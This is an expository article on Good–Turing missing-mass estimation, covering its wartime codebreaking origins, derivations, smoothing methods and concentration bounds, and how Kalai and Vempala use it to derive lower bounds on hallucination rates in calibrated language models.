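# Good–Turing missing-mass estimation as the basis of hallucination lower bounds

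## Unseen outcomes and fabricated facts

Good–Turing estimation uses a sample to estimate the probability that the next draw will be something not yet seen. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of items that appeared exactly once. Alan Turing devised the method during the Second World War, and his assistant I. J. Good published it in 1953. Kalai and Vempala (2024) applied it to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They proved that a model whose probabilities are accurate in a certain sense must produce false statements of certain kinds, at a rate close to the share of such facts that occur exactly once in its training text.

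### What a sample leaves out

A probability distribution over items assigns each possible item a number between zero and one, and the numbers add up to one. Suppose half the fish in a pond are carp and the other half are split equally among 500 rare species, so each rare species makes up a thousandth of the pond. If all fish are equally easy to catch, these shares are also the probabilities of catching each species on the next cast. If an angler catches n fish, throwing each one back before casting again, the catches form an independent sample, meaning that each draw comes from the same distribution and no draw affects another.

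After 100 casts, the angler wants to estimate the probability of each species. The obvious estimate is its observed frequency, the number of times it came up divided by n. This works well for carp but badly for the rare species. About 450 of the 500 rare species will not have come up at all, so their estimated probability is zero, although each has a real probability of one in a thousand. Together they make up about 45% of the pond, so nearly half of further casts will bring up a species whose estimated probability is zero. More casts reduce the number of unseen species, but the estimate for any species still unseen remains zero.

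The total probability of the items absent from a sample is the missing mass, M. Berend and Kontorovich (2018) point out in *The Missing Mass Problem* that it matters in almost any application that involves sampling from a large discrete set, such as fish or the words in a text. The angler cannot calculate it directly, because that would require the probabilities he is trying to learn. One remedy, which goes back to Laplace, is to add one to every count, including the zeros. This method requires a complete list of the species in the pond, and even with the list it can go wrong. Here it would put the missing mass at about 75%.

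### Codebreaking at Bletchley Park

Turing met this problem at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where he led the attack on the German Navy's version of the Enigma cipher machine. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*, dates the statistical ideas to 1940 or 1941. The details stayed secret long after that, and Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, reconstructs them from declassified documents and Good's later accounts.

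When enciphering a message, a German operator chose a trigram (a group of three letters) from a book and disguised it with one of nine tables. The British eventually had all nine tables, but they still had to work out which one was in use on a given day. They could apply each table to intercepted groups and see which trigrams resulted. This helped only because the operators chose unevenly, favouring trigrams at the top of the blocks of 25 in which the book listed them, especially on its central pages. A table that kept producing popular trigrams was therefore probably the right one.

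To score the tables properly, the codebreakers needed to estimate a probability for each of the 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 possible trigrams from a fairly small record of past choices. They could not use observed frequencies, because every trigram not yet on record would have had a probability of zero, and the correct table would have been ruled out the first time an operator picked a new one.

Turing solved this by considering not only the count of the trigram in question but also how many different trigrams had occurred once, how many twice, and so on. After the war his interests moved to computers, and with his permission Good developed the idea in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (*Biometrika*, 1953). Good wrote about animals, with asides on literary vocabulary and chess openings, and credited Turing with the central formula. He did not mention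 ciphers or his employer, the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Good did not reveal the estimator's original purpose until 2000.

The formula implies that the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is roughly the number of singletons, meaning species seen exactly once, divided by n. The argument about language models depends on this estimate. In the pond, about 45 species should turn up exactly once in 100 casts, which gives an estimate of 45%, close to the true chance. The angler can make this estimate without a list of species or a theory of how common the rare ones are.

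### Language models and false statements

A language model is also a probability distribution, over texts instead of fish. It handles a text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token given the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities of a text's tokens gives the probability of the whole text. So the same model can predict how a text will continue or write new text by drawing one token after another.

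Kalai and Vempala stress that a model can be bad at generating true statements because it is good at predicting text. Their example is a sentence reporting that a named woman ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna" helps its user type. But if a model uses the same probabilities to write such sentences from scratch, nearly all of them will be false.

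Such an invention is called a hallucination, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as a plausible but false statement that a language model generates. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

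Kalai and Vempala define hallucination more precisely for their mathematical analysis. They call any plausible piece of information, true or false, a factoid, and they assume that the training text contains no errors. A factoid is then a fact if the distribution behind the training text gives it positive probability, and a hallucination otherwise. They leave aside errors in reporting a document the user supplied, since a program could in principle check the output against the document and discard the mistakes.

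Probably no training text states that 572 is smaller than 120,523, but a model that has learned the rule for comparing numbers can still get it right. A stranger's birthday is arbitrary in the sense that no rule leads to it. OpenAI illustrates the difference with photographs of pets. Given enough labelled examples, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of examples will teach it to work out an animal's date of birth from its picture.

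Models do make mistakes on rule-governed questions, but for other reasons. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. A later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), attributes this kind of error to models processing tokens rather than letters. Counting singletons does not help predict such errors.

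The facts at risk of hallucination are both arbitrary and rare in the training text. No rule yields the capital of Australia, but the text mentions it so often that a model can learn it. Invented references to books and articles are one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, yet most real titles should appear many times in a large body of text, because authors and publishers advertise their work. Kalai and Vempala accept that their theorem therefore gives no reason for models to invent references, and they suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

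### Calibration

The theorem applies to calibrated models. Kalai and Vempala illustrate calibration with an example from the statistician Philip Dawid. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage she gives. This requirement is easy to meet. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, even though her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

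For a model that generates statements, calibration is defined over factoids instead of days. If the model is calibrated, all the factoids to which it gives a probability of, for instance, one in a million have an average probability of one in a million under the true distribution. Some may be more likely than that, and many may be false and have probability zero.

Four imaginary models show how calibration and truthfulness come apart:

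- A perfect copy of the true distribution is calibrated and never hallucinates.
- A model that gives every factoid the same probability is calibrated too, and hallucinates almost all the time.
- A model that only repeats statements from its training text never hallucinates, but it is not calibrated, because it gives no probability to the facts that its training text happened to miss.
- A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates and is not calibrated, since real text says a good deal else.

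We have a reason to expect real models to be roughly calibrated after pretraining, the first stage of training, which fits a model to a huge body of text. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on each of a large group of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering those probabilities slightly would improve the fit. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that pretraining should already have made such easy improvements, at least where the model can readily learn the correction.

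### The argument in four steps

Suppose a training text contains 10,000 true statements of people's birthdays, each drawn independently from the same source. Of these, 2,000 are about a person whose birthday the text states only once.

1. Singletons estimate the missing mass. There are 2,000 singletons among 10,000 statements, so the next true statement from the same source has a chance of about 20% of giving a birthday that the training text lacks.
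2. A calibrated generator must put at least about that much probability on statements absent from the training text. If it put only 5% there, such statements would turn up in real text far more often than its probabilities implied.
3. Almost all the unseen statements are false. For a person whose birthday the text omits, one date is right and 364 are wrong, and nothing in the text favours the right one.
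4. So the generator hallucinates at about that rate. Of the 20% of its output that goes to unseen birthdays, lucky guesses account for about one part in 365, and some 19.9% of its birthday statements are false.

Kalai and colleagues use the same figure in their 2025 paper. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a model fresh from pretraining to hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The four steps don't depend on the model's architecture or on mistakes in its training text. Real training text does contain mistakes, which would tend to raise the hallucination rate.

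The perfect copy is calibrated and invents nothing, but the third step keeps it from being a counterexample. To build it, a training algorithm would have to pick out the true birthdays from all the unseen ones, and the training text does not contain that information. An algorithm could guess them by luck, so the theorem holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

### Which models the argument covers

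The "must" in Kalai and Vempala's title applies only to "calibrated" models, and they state that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. It applies chiefly to base models, which have only been pretrained. The chatbots people use have also been through post-training, in which developers adjust a model to follow instructions, often using human ratings, and try to reduce its false statements. Post-training usually damages calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models on multiple-choice exam questions. The average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy was between 4 and 10 percentage points in the base models and between 11 and 42 in the post-trained versions, which were set up as chatbots, even though all six had become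 more accurate. One explanation, from *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), is that developers optimise what they measure and generally do not measure calibration.

Multiple-choice results are only indirect evidence for the theorem, which concerns the probability of whole statements, not of the letters A to D. Nakkiran and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They sampled many free-form answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and checked whether the largest group's share matched how often that answer was right. By this measure, base models answering in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated, and post-trained models were not. This test still covers only answers to set questions, while Kalai and Vempala's calibration covers everything a model might assert unprompted.

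The theorem's lower bound on hallucination does not apply to a model that has lost its calibration, but losing calibration does not make a model truthful. Its error rate depends heavily on what it does when it lacks an answer. OpenAI reports results for two of its post-trained models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. The share of correct answers was almost the same, at 24% for o4-mini and 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

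## How counting singletons estimates the missing mass

The birthday argument began by treating 2,000 singletons among 10,000 statements as evidence that the next statement had about a 20% chance of giving a new birthday. It isn't obvious why the number of things seen once should reveal anything about things never seen. One derivation of the estimate takes a few lines. Good's own is longer, and also gives estimates for the items that did turn up. A sample of ten draws is enough to follow both:

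A A A B B C C D E F

A came up three times, B and C twice each, and D, E and F once each. We do not know what else the source can produce, or how often.

### Leaving one draw out

We want the probability that an eleventh draw would be new, but we have only ten draws. We can use each of the ten as a substitute for the eleventh by removing it from the sample, checking whether the other nine contain the same item, and then putting it back.

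If the removed draw is an A, two As remain among the other nine, so it does not count as new. Removing a B or a C also leaves a copy in the sample. Only D, E and F have no other copy, so three of the ten tests come out "new" and the estimate is 3/10. In any sample, a removed draw is absent from the rest exactly when its item is a singleton, so the procedure always gives the number of singletons divided by n, which is the Good–Turing estimate, GT.

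Statisticians call this procedure leave-one-out cross-validation, and it can also estimate the chance of other events on the next draw. Ney and Essen (1993) derived the Good–Turing formula from it in *Estimating 'small' probabilities by leaving-one-out*, while working on models of word pairs in English. *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) gives the derivation in one page.

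The substitution is fair because the draws are independent and come from the same distribution. A draw removed from the sample is as likely to have a value absent from the remaining nine as a new draw is to have a value absent from any sample of nine. The only flaw is that this estimates the missing mass for a sample of nine, and we wanted it for a sample of ten. The missing mass is slightly larger on average after nine draws than after ten, so the estimate should be slightly too high on average.

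### The expected value and the bias

Let p(x) be the true probability of item x, and let M_n be the missing mass after n draws. Both GT and M_n vary from sample to sample, so we find how much GT overestimates M_n by comparing their expected values, meaning their averages over all the samples of size n that the source might produce.

Each draw avoids x with probability 1 − p(x), so x is absent from all n draws with probability (1 − p(x))^n. When it is absent, it adds p(x) to the missing mass. Summing over all items gives

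E[M_n] = Σ p(x)(1 − p(x))^n.

For x to be a singleton, one draw must produce it and the other n − 1 must not. Any of the n draws could be the one, so the probability is n p(x)(1 − p(x))^(n−1). Summing over items gives the expected number of singletons, and dividing by n gives

E[GT] = Σ p(x)(1 − p(x))^(n−1) = E[M_{n−1}].

So the average value of GT exactly equals the average missing mass for a sample one draw shorter than the real one. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, trace the estimator's form and properties to this identity. The identity holds for every distribution, including those with infinitely many possible items. For example, when n = 1, the only draw is always a singleton, so GT is 1, which is the missing mass before any draws.

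The bias is the difference between the expected estimate and the expected truth for n draws:

E[GT] − E[M_n] = Σ p(x)(1 − p(x))^(n−1) × [1 − (1 − p(x))] = Σ p(x) × p(x)(1 − p(x))^(n−1).

In the last sum, the factor p(x)(1 − p(x))^(n−1) is 1/n times the probability that x is a singleton. The whole sum is therefore 1/n times the expected total probability of the singletons. That total is between 0 and 1, so the bias is between 0 and 1/n. McAllester and Schapire prove this in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* as one case of a theorem about items seen any number of times.

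In the pond with 500 rare species, 100 casts give an expected estimate of 45.285% and an expected missing mass of 45.240%. There are about 45 singletons, each with a true probability of one in a thousand, so their total probability is about 4.5%. Dividing that by the 100 casts gives the gap of 0.045 percentage points.

The bias is never negative, so it can make a lower bound on hallucination look stronger than it is. But with a million training statements, the bias is at most one in a million. Random variation between samples matters far more. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, puts the worst-case average squared error at about 0.6/n, so the typical error can shrink as slowly as 1/√n.

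### Good's route to the general rule

Good estimated the true probability of an item seen r times, for any r, and the missing mass comes from the case r = 0. N_r is the number of different items seen exactly r times. In the ten draws, N_1 = 3, N_2 = 2, N_3 = 1, and N_r = 0 for all larger r.

His argument uses Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Suppose a population has s species. Someone picks one of the species at random, with each equally likely, and finds that it occurs r times in a sample of n. The problem is to estimate that species' true probability.

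Before looking at the sample, each species had a chance of 1/s of being the one picked. A species with true probability p occurs r times in n draws with probability C(n, r) p^r (1 − p)^(n−r), where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r draws out of n. Bayes's theorem multiplies these two numbers for each species and rescales the results to add up to one. Since 1/s and C(n, r) are the same for every species, they cancel, and the expected probability of the species is

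Σ p^(r+1) (1 − p)^(n−r) ÷ Σ p^r (1 − p)^(n−r),

with both sums running over all the species in the population.

This looks useless, because it depends on the very probabilities we are trying to find. Good's step was to notice that both sums are expected counts in disguise. Multiply the lower sum by C(n, r) and it becomes the expected number of species seen r times in n draws. Multiply the upper one by C(n+1, r+1) and it becomes the expected number seen r + 1 times in n + 1 draws. The first multiplier divided by the second is (r+1)/(n+1), so

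expected probability = (r+1)/(n+1) × E[N_{r+1} in n+1 draws] ÷ E[N_r in n draws].

Up to this point the calculation is exact. Good then made two approximations, replacing n + 1 by n and the expected counts by the counts in the actual sample. An item seen r times then has an estimated probability of (r+1)N_{r+1}/(nN_r). There are N_r such items, so together they hold about

(r+1)N_{r+1}/n.

Setting r = 0 gives N_1/n, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass. The number of unseen species, N_0, cancels, so the angler doesn't need a list of the species in the pond.

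We would now call this an empirical Bayes method. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior, a set of probabilities fixed before seeing the data. Here the prior is the population's mixture of common and rare species. This mixture is unknown, but the sample supplies the features of it that the formula needs. Good thought this information was considerable and pointed out that adding a constant to every count makes no use of it.

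Herbert Robbins developed empirical Bayes as a general approach in the 1950s. *Admissibility of Estimators of the Probability of Unobserved Outcomes* (Cohen and Sackrowitz, 1990) treats his estimator of the missing mass as essentially the same as Good's. In the notation of *Besting Good–Turing* (Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2025), f(r) is the probability that an item has a count of r, and the best estimate of n times the item's true probability is then (r+1)f(r+1)/f(r). This is Good's formula with the observed counts N_r replaced by the corresponding probabilities f(r).

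Leaving one draw out leads to the same general rule. If an item occurs r + 1 times in the sample, then taking out one of its draws leaves r copies behind. There are (r+1)N_{r+1} draws of this kind, so the share of tests in which the removed item occurs r times among the rest is (r+1)N_{r+1}/n. For the ten draws, the rule gives the following:

| Times seen | Items | Share of the draws | Estimated total probability |
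|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unknown | 0 | 1 × 3/10 = 0.3 |
| 1 | D, E, F | 0.3 | 2 × 2/10 = 0.4 |
| 2 | B, C | 0.4 | 3 × 1/10 = 0.3 |
| 3 | A | 0.3 | 4 × 0/10 = 0 |

Each group's estimated mass is the share of the draws in the group one row below it. The estimate is 0.3 for the unseen items (the singletons' share), 0.4 for the singletons (B and C's share), and 0.3 for B and C together (A's share). The estimates add up to 1 because each of the ten draws counts once.

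The table also gives a rough estimate of the bias in such a small sample. The singletons' total probability is an estimated 0.4, and a tenth of that is 0.04, so an estimate of 0.3 is probably about 0.04 too high on average. McAllester and Schapire note that subtracting this correction would reduce the largest possible bias from 1/n to 2/(n(n−1)), but they do not think it worthwhile because the random error is much larger.

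### Why practical versions smooth the counts

In the last row of the table, the rule gives A a probability of zero, which is absurd because A is the most common item in the sample. The leave-one-out version shows why this happens. Removing an A leaves only two As, so the removed item never appears three times among the other nine draws.

The other rows also have problems. D, E and F share 0.4, or about 0.13 each, although each made up only 0.1 of the sample. Seen items should generally have estimates below their observed frequencies, because part of the total has to go to unseen items. Gale and Sampson (1995), in *Good-Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears*, expect this reduction at every count, though it should be proportionally smaller at higher counts.

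A sample larger than ten draws still has this problem, but at higher counts. Gale and Sampson work through 30,902 short sequences of speech sounds from a database of recorded English. Of the different sequences, 120 occurred once, so the estimated missing mass is 120/30,902, or about 0.4%. Of another 10,000 sequences from similar speech, about 39 should be of a kind not in the database. That estimate is sensible, but the rule also gives a probability of zero to any sequence that occurred 10 times, because no sequence occurred exactly 11 times. The gaps between observed counts widen as the counts increase, because few items are common and their counts are scattered.

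The exact formula uses expected counts, which fall off smoothly where the observed counts jump between zero and one. The remedy is therefore to smooth the observed counts before applying the rule, and much of Good's paper describes ways to do this. He pictured the counts as piles of pennies, with N_r pennies in pile r, and smoothing as moving pennies between neighbouring piles, seldom by much more than √r places. He accepted freehand curves, and he suggested smoothing the same data two or three times, perhaps with different people, to see how reliable the results were.

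Gale and Sampson wanted a more mechanical method. Their Simple Good–Turing method spreads each non-zero count over the gaps on either side of it, plots the results against r on logarithmic axes, and fits a straight line. In about a dozen very different sets of language data, they found that the points lay close to a line with a slope between −1 and −2. A line with a slope of −1.5 would treat an item seen once as if it had occurred 0.71 times, and an item seen ten times as if it had occurred 9.5 times, which is the pattern they expected. For the lowest counts, the raw numbers may be more accurate than the line, so the method uses them until the two estimates no longer differ significantly.

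A cruder fix, which Han and colleagues analyse, is to add one to N_{r+1} in the formula and then rescale so the probabilities sum to one. In the ten-draw sample, this gives A a probability of 0.2, B and C 0.15 each, D, E and F 0.1 each, and the unseen items 0.2 together. The fix removes the absurd estimates but lowers the estimated missing mass by a third. In a sample with thousands of singletons, adding one to their number would make almost no difference, though the rescaling still could. Practitioners also commonly use plain observed frequencies for items above some chosen count, because these are more accurate than Good–Turing for common items.

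Han and colleagues object that all these choices are somewhat arbitrary and that the results depend on them. Their method directly estimates the mixture of common and rare items by finding the one that makes the observed counts most probable, then applies Bayes's theorem. It consistently beat Good–Turing in simulations and on English text and US census data. Those tests involved estimating the probability of every item, which is harder than estimating the missing mass alone.

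Smoothing is mostly unnecessary for estimating the missing mass. The estimate uses only N_1, which is usually the largest of the counts in data with many rare items, and the most reliable relative to its size. Good thought that smoothing N_1 would usually change the estimate very little. The hallucination bound also uses the raw number of singletons, so the problems with A do not affect it.

### A share of draws, not of distinct items

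The ten draws contain six distinct items, three of which are singletons. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is therefore 3/10. Dividing by the number of distinct items instead would wrongly give 50%. The denominator is the number of draws because the leave-one-out derivation runs one test per draw, so A gets three tests and D gets one. This weighting is appropriate because the next draw is also more likely to be a common item than a rare one.

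The two shares can differ widely. In the pond, 100 casts should bring up about 49 species, about 45 of them exactly once. More than nine in ten of the observed species are therefore singletons, while the missing mass and the Good–Turing estimate are both about 45%. Because a sample cannot contain more distinct items than draws, the singleton share of distinct items is never smaller than the Good–Turing estimate. The two are equal only if no item repeats or there are no singletons.

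The usual wording of the hallucination result makes this mistake easy to make. Kalai and Vempala's abstract refers to the "fraction of facts that occur exactly once in the training data", which most readers would take to mean a fraction of distinct facts. But their formula for the monofact rate, their name for the Good–Turing estimate computed on facts, divides by n, the number of training documents. (In their model, each document contains at most one fact.) In the example from Kalai and colleagues, where 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the 20% must also be a share of statements, because their formal definition divides by the number of training examples. Even specialists describe the estimate loosely. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2017) gives the correct formula but describes it as "the proportion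 of symbols seen just once".

Suppose a training text states the birthdays of 4,000 people in 10,000 statements, and 20% of the people appear once. That makes 800 singletons, so the Good–Turing estimate is 800/10,000, or 8%. Someone who mistook the 20% for the monofact rate would expect at least two and a half times as much hallucination as the theorem implies.

Kalai and Vempala consider the objection that a text the size of the web might contain hardly any facts that appear only once. They reply in part that under power-law distributions, where a few items are very common and a great many are rare, a constant fraction of distinct entities often appears exactly once however large the data set becomes. Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that this fraction does settle at a constant for a broad class of such distributions. But the missing mass of any fixed distribution shrinks towards zero as the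 sample grows, and the expected Good–Turing estimate, which is a share of all statements, shrinks with it. If the constant is one half, about half the distinct facts in a large sample of any size will be singletons, but a hundredfold increase in the number of statements will cut the Good–Turing estimate roughly tenfold.

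## How close the estimate comes to the truth

Over many training texts, the average Good–Turing estimate is within 1/n of the average missing mass. But a developer has only one training text, and the estimate from it can be too high or too low. The hallucination bound needs a limit on how far the estimate can exceed the missing mass. For example, suppose 20% of the birthday statements are singletons, so the estimate is 20%. If the true missing mass is 5%, the four-step argument supports a hallucination rate of only about 5%.

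### Two quantities that vary

A concentration inequality puts an upper limit on the probability that a random quantity falls far from its mean. For example, Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 inequality implies that the share of heads in n tosses of a fair coin differs from one half by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). For 10,000 tosses and ε = 0.02, this upper limit is about 0.0007.

For a given failure probability δ, the same inequality gives a margin of error of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). The margin shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many tosses. It grows slowly as δ shrinks, because δ appears inside a logarithm. Reducing δ from 5% to one in a million only about doubles the margin.

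The missing mass M depends on the sample, so it varies along with the estimate, whereas a fair coin's probability of heads is always one half. Two anglers who each cast 100 times in the same pond will usually catch different species, so each has a different missing mass to estimate. A proof that GT is close to M therefore has to show that GT is close to its mean, that M is close to its mean, and that the two means are close to each other. The difference between the means is the bias, which is at most 1/n.

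### The number of singletons is stable

Replacing one draw lowers one item's count and raises another's, so it changes the number of singletons by at most two, and GT by at most 2/n. In the sample A A A B B C C D E F, for example, replacing the D with a second E removes two singletons, because D no longer occurs and E now occurs twice. Replacing a B with a new item G adds two, because the other B and the G each occur once.

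This is the condition for McDiarmid's inequality, which covers any function of independent draws. Suppose that changing draw i, and nothing else, can move the function by at most c_i. Then with probability at least 1 − δ the function exceeds its mean by no more than

√(ln(1/δ) × Σc_i² ÷ 2),

and the same limit holds for falling below the mean. For GT every c_i is 2/n, so the squares add up to n × 4/n² = 4/n and the margin is √(2 ln(1/δ)/n). With 10,000 statements and δ = 0.05, that is 2.4 percentage points, whatever the distribution.

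### Why the same argument fails for the missing mass

Suppose a source produces item A with probability 0.3, and a sample contains A only once. Replacing that draw can raise the missing mass by nearly 0.3. McDiarmid's inequality uses the largest change possible in any sample, however improbable, so every c_i would have to be about 0.3. For 10,000 draws and δ = 0.05, the margin would then be 37, which is useless for a quantity between 0 and 1. The margin also grows with n.

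But a sample in which one draw matters this much essentially never occurs. The source should produce about 3,000 As in 10,000 draws, and the probability of getting at most one is below 10^(−1500).

McAllester and Schapire used this fact in 2000 to repair the argument. They showed that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample contains every item whose probability is above 2 ln(n/δ)/n. For a million draws and δ = 0.05, this cut-off is about 34 in a million. They then defined a trimmed missing mass, which counts only the unseen items below the cut-off. It almost always equals the full missing mass, and the means of the two differ by at most 1/n. Replacing one draw changes the trimmed mass by at most twice the cut-off, so McDiarmid's inequality applies.

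The price is a logarithm. Each draw can now move the quantity by something of order (ln n)/n instead of 1/n, so the margin shrinks only as (ln n)/√n. McAllester and Schapire removed the logarithm in one direction by treating unseen items with probabilities above and below 1/n separately. With probability at least 1 − δ,

M ≤ GT + 4.56√(ln(3/δ)/n).

The upper bound keeps the missing mass from being much larger than the estimate. A lower bound on hallucination needs the opposite guarantee, that the missing mass is not much smaller than the estimate. The paper that proved the upper bound left open whether an equally good guarantee existed in that direction.

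### Treating absences as independent

The answer came from McAllester and Ortiz (2003), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error*. They wrote the missing mass as a sum,

M = Σ p(x)Z(x),

where Z(x) is 1 if item x is absent from the sample and 0 if it is present. The terms are not independent. If no draw produced x, all n draws went to other items, which makes those items less likely to be absent. Statisticians call this negative association. It helps, because such variables tend to offset one another. Any limit of the exponential kind that holds for independent variables with the same individual probabilities also holds for these, so the proof can treat the absences as independent.

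Even with independent terms, applying Hoeffding's inequality to this sum gives only a weak limit, e^(−2ε²/Σp(x)²), on the probability of an error of at least ε. In the pond, the carp contribute 0.5² = 0.25 to the sum of squares, so the limit never drops below e^(−8ε²), however long the angler fishes. For an error of ten percentage points, that is 92%. The limit is weak because it depends on how much the carp would add to the missing mass if none were caught, but not on the probability of catching none, which is 2^(−100) after 100 casts.

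For the direction that matters to hallucination, McAllester and Ortiz used an inequality that weights each item by its probability of being absent, q(x) = (1 − p(x))^n:

P(M ≤ E[M] − ε) ≤ exp(−ε² ÷ (2Σp(x)²q(x))).

The factor q(x) is at most e^(−np(x)), and the product p e^(−np) is largest at p = 1/n, where it equals 1/(en), with e ≈ 2.718. Each term p(x)²q(x) is therefore at most p(x)/(en), and since the probabilities add up to one, the sum is at most 1/(en). The limit becomes e^(−(e/2)nε²), or about e^(−1.36nε²). Common items no longer weaken the limit, because their large probabilities are multiplied by their tiny chances of being absent.

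The upward direction needs a more delicate tool, an inequality that Michael Kearns and Lawrence Saul published in 1998 for variables that are nearly always 0 or nearly always 1. The argument has four steps:

1. For any λ ≥ 0, the probability that M exceeds its mean by ε is at most e^(−λε) times the expected value of e^(λ(M − E[M])).
2. If the absences are independent, this expected value is a product with one factor for each item.
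3. The Kearns–Saul inequality implies that the factor for item x is at most exp(λ²p(x)²/(4 ln(1/q(x)))). Since ln(1/q(x)) is at least np(x), the factor is at most exp(λ²p(x)/(4n)).
4. Multiplying the factors adds their exponents, which gives at most exp(λ²/(4n)). Setting λ = 2nε makes the limit e^(−nε²).

The proof had a gap, because Kearns and Saul had only sketched the argument for their inequality. Berend and Kontorovich (2012), in *On the Concentration of the Missing Mass*, report that they could not complete the sketch or find a full proof elsewhere, so they supplied one by a different route. They also raised the constant for downward errors from 1.36 to 1.92. The two limits are now

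P(M ≥ E[M] + ε) ≤ e^(−nε²) and P(M ≤ E[M] − ε) ≤ e^(−1.92nε²).

Both hold for every distribution and every sample size.

### Combining the parts

Kalai and Vempala combine these results in an appendix. There are four ways to fail, since GT and M can each be too high or too low, and each gets a quarter of the total failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of the following then hold:

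- GT is within √(2 ln(4/δ)/n) of its mean.
- M is within √(ln(4/δ)/n) of its mean. For simplicity they use the weaker constant of 1 in both directions.
- The two means differ by at most 1/n.

The largest possible gap between M and GT is the sum of the three. Since 1 + √2 is just under 2.42,

|M − GT| ≤ 1/n + 2.42√(ln(4/δ)/n).

The hallucination proof needs only one direction, in which GT is too high or M is too low. Each of these failures can have half of δ, and the constant of 1.92 now helps. The result is M ≥ GT − 1/n − 2.14√(ln(2/δ)/n). To tidy this up, Kalai and Vempala raise 2.14 to √6, or about 2.45, which leaves enough room to absorb the 1/n:

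M ≥ GT − √(6 ln(2/δ)/n), for any δ up to 1/3.

In samples of six draws or fewer, the right-hand side is negative, so the inequality holds trivially. The limit on δ also doesn't restrict the hallucination proof, because the proof allots only a third of its total failure probability to this step. The error term then becomes √(6 ln(6/δ)/n). At 99% confidence this is 6.2/√n, which Kalai and Vempala round up to 7/√n in their introduction.

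The table gives the margins at δ = 0.05, with the original two-sided bound for comparison.

| n | Two-sided, McAllester and Schapire | Two-sided, Kalai and Vempala | One-sided, Kalai and Vempala |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 0.79 | 0.051 | 0.047 |
| 10^6 | 0.11 | 0.0051 | 0.0047 |
| 10^9 | 0.0046 | 0.00016 | 0.00015 |

If the estimate for the 10,000 birthday statements is 20%, we can be 95% confident that the missing mass is between about 15% and 25%. For the angler's 100 casts, the margin is plus or minus 52 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful, even though the estimate itself is usually good.

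These errors are additive, so they are not very informative when the missing mass is itself tiny. The relative error depends on the tail of the distribution. The sample size n is the number of statements, not tokens. A specialised kind of fact may appear in only a few thousand statements within a text of trillions of tokens, so an estimate for that kind alone has a wide margin of error.

### The typical error

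The guarantees allow for the worst possible distribution and for very unlucky samples. The mean squared error, the average of (GT − M)² over all samples, is a better guide to what usually happens. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, found a simple formula for it. Apart from terms that shrink faster than 1/n, the mean squared error is

(1/n) × E[2N_2/n + GT(1 − GT)],

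where N_2 is the number of items seen exactly twice, so that 2N_2/n is their share of the draws. Both terms in the bracket come from the sample, so anyone who can count singletons and pairs can also estimate how far off the estimate is likely to be.

Suppose the birthday text mentions 2,000 people once and 1,000 people exactly twice. The bracket is then 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.36. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a typical error of 0.6 percentage points, compared with a guaranteed margin of 5.1 points. In the pond example, the estimate after 100 casts is 45%, with a typical error of about 5.4 points.

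The formula also gives a bound on the worst-case error. GT(1 − GT) is at most 1/4, and the term for pairs is at most about 1/e, or 0.368, on average, so the mean squared error is at most about 0.618/n. The true maximum is slightly lower because the two terms do not peak together. Rajaraman and colleagues found that a source with about 1.17n equally likely items reaches 0.608/n. Skorski later proved that, to leading order, no distribution gives a larger error. An earlier paper had stated this result without publishing a proof.

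Skorski also worked out the worst case for a source with a limited number of possible items. The constant stays at 0.608 until that number falls below 1.17n, then drops, reaching about 0.08 with ten draws for every possible item. The worst distribution in that case puts part of the probability on a single item and spreads the rest evenly.

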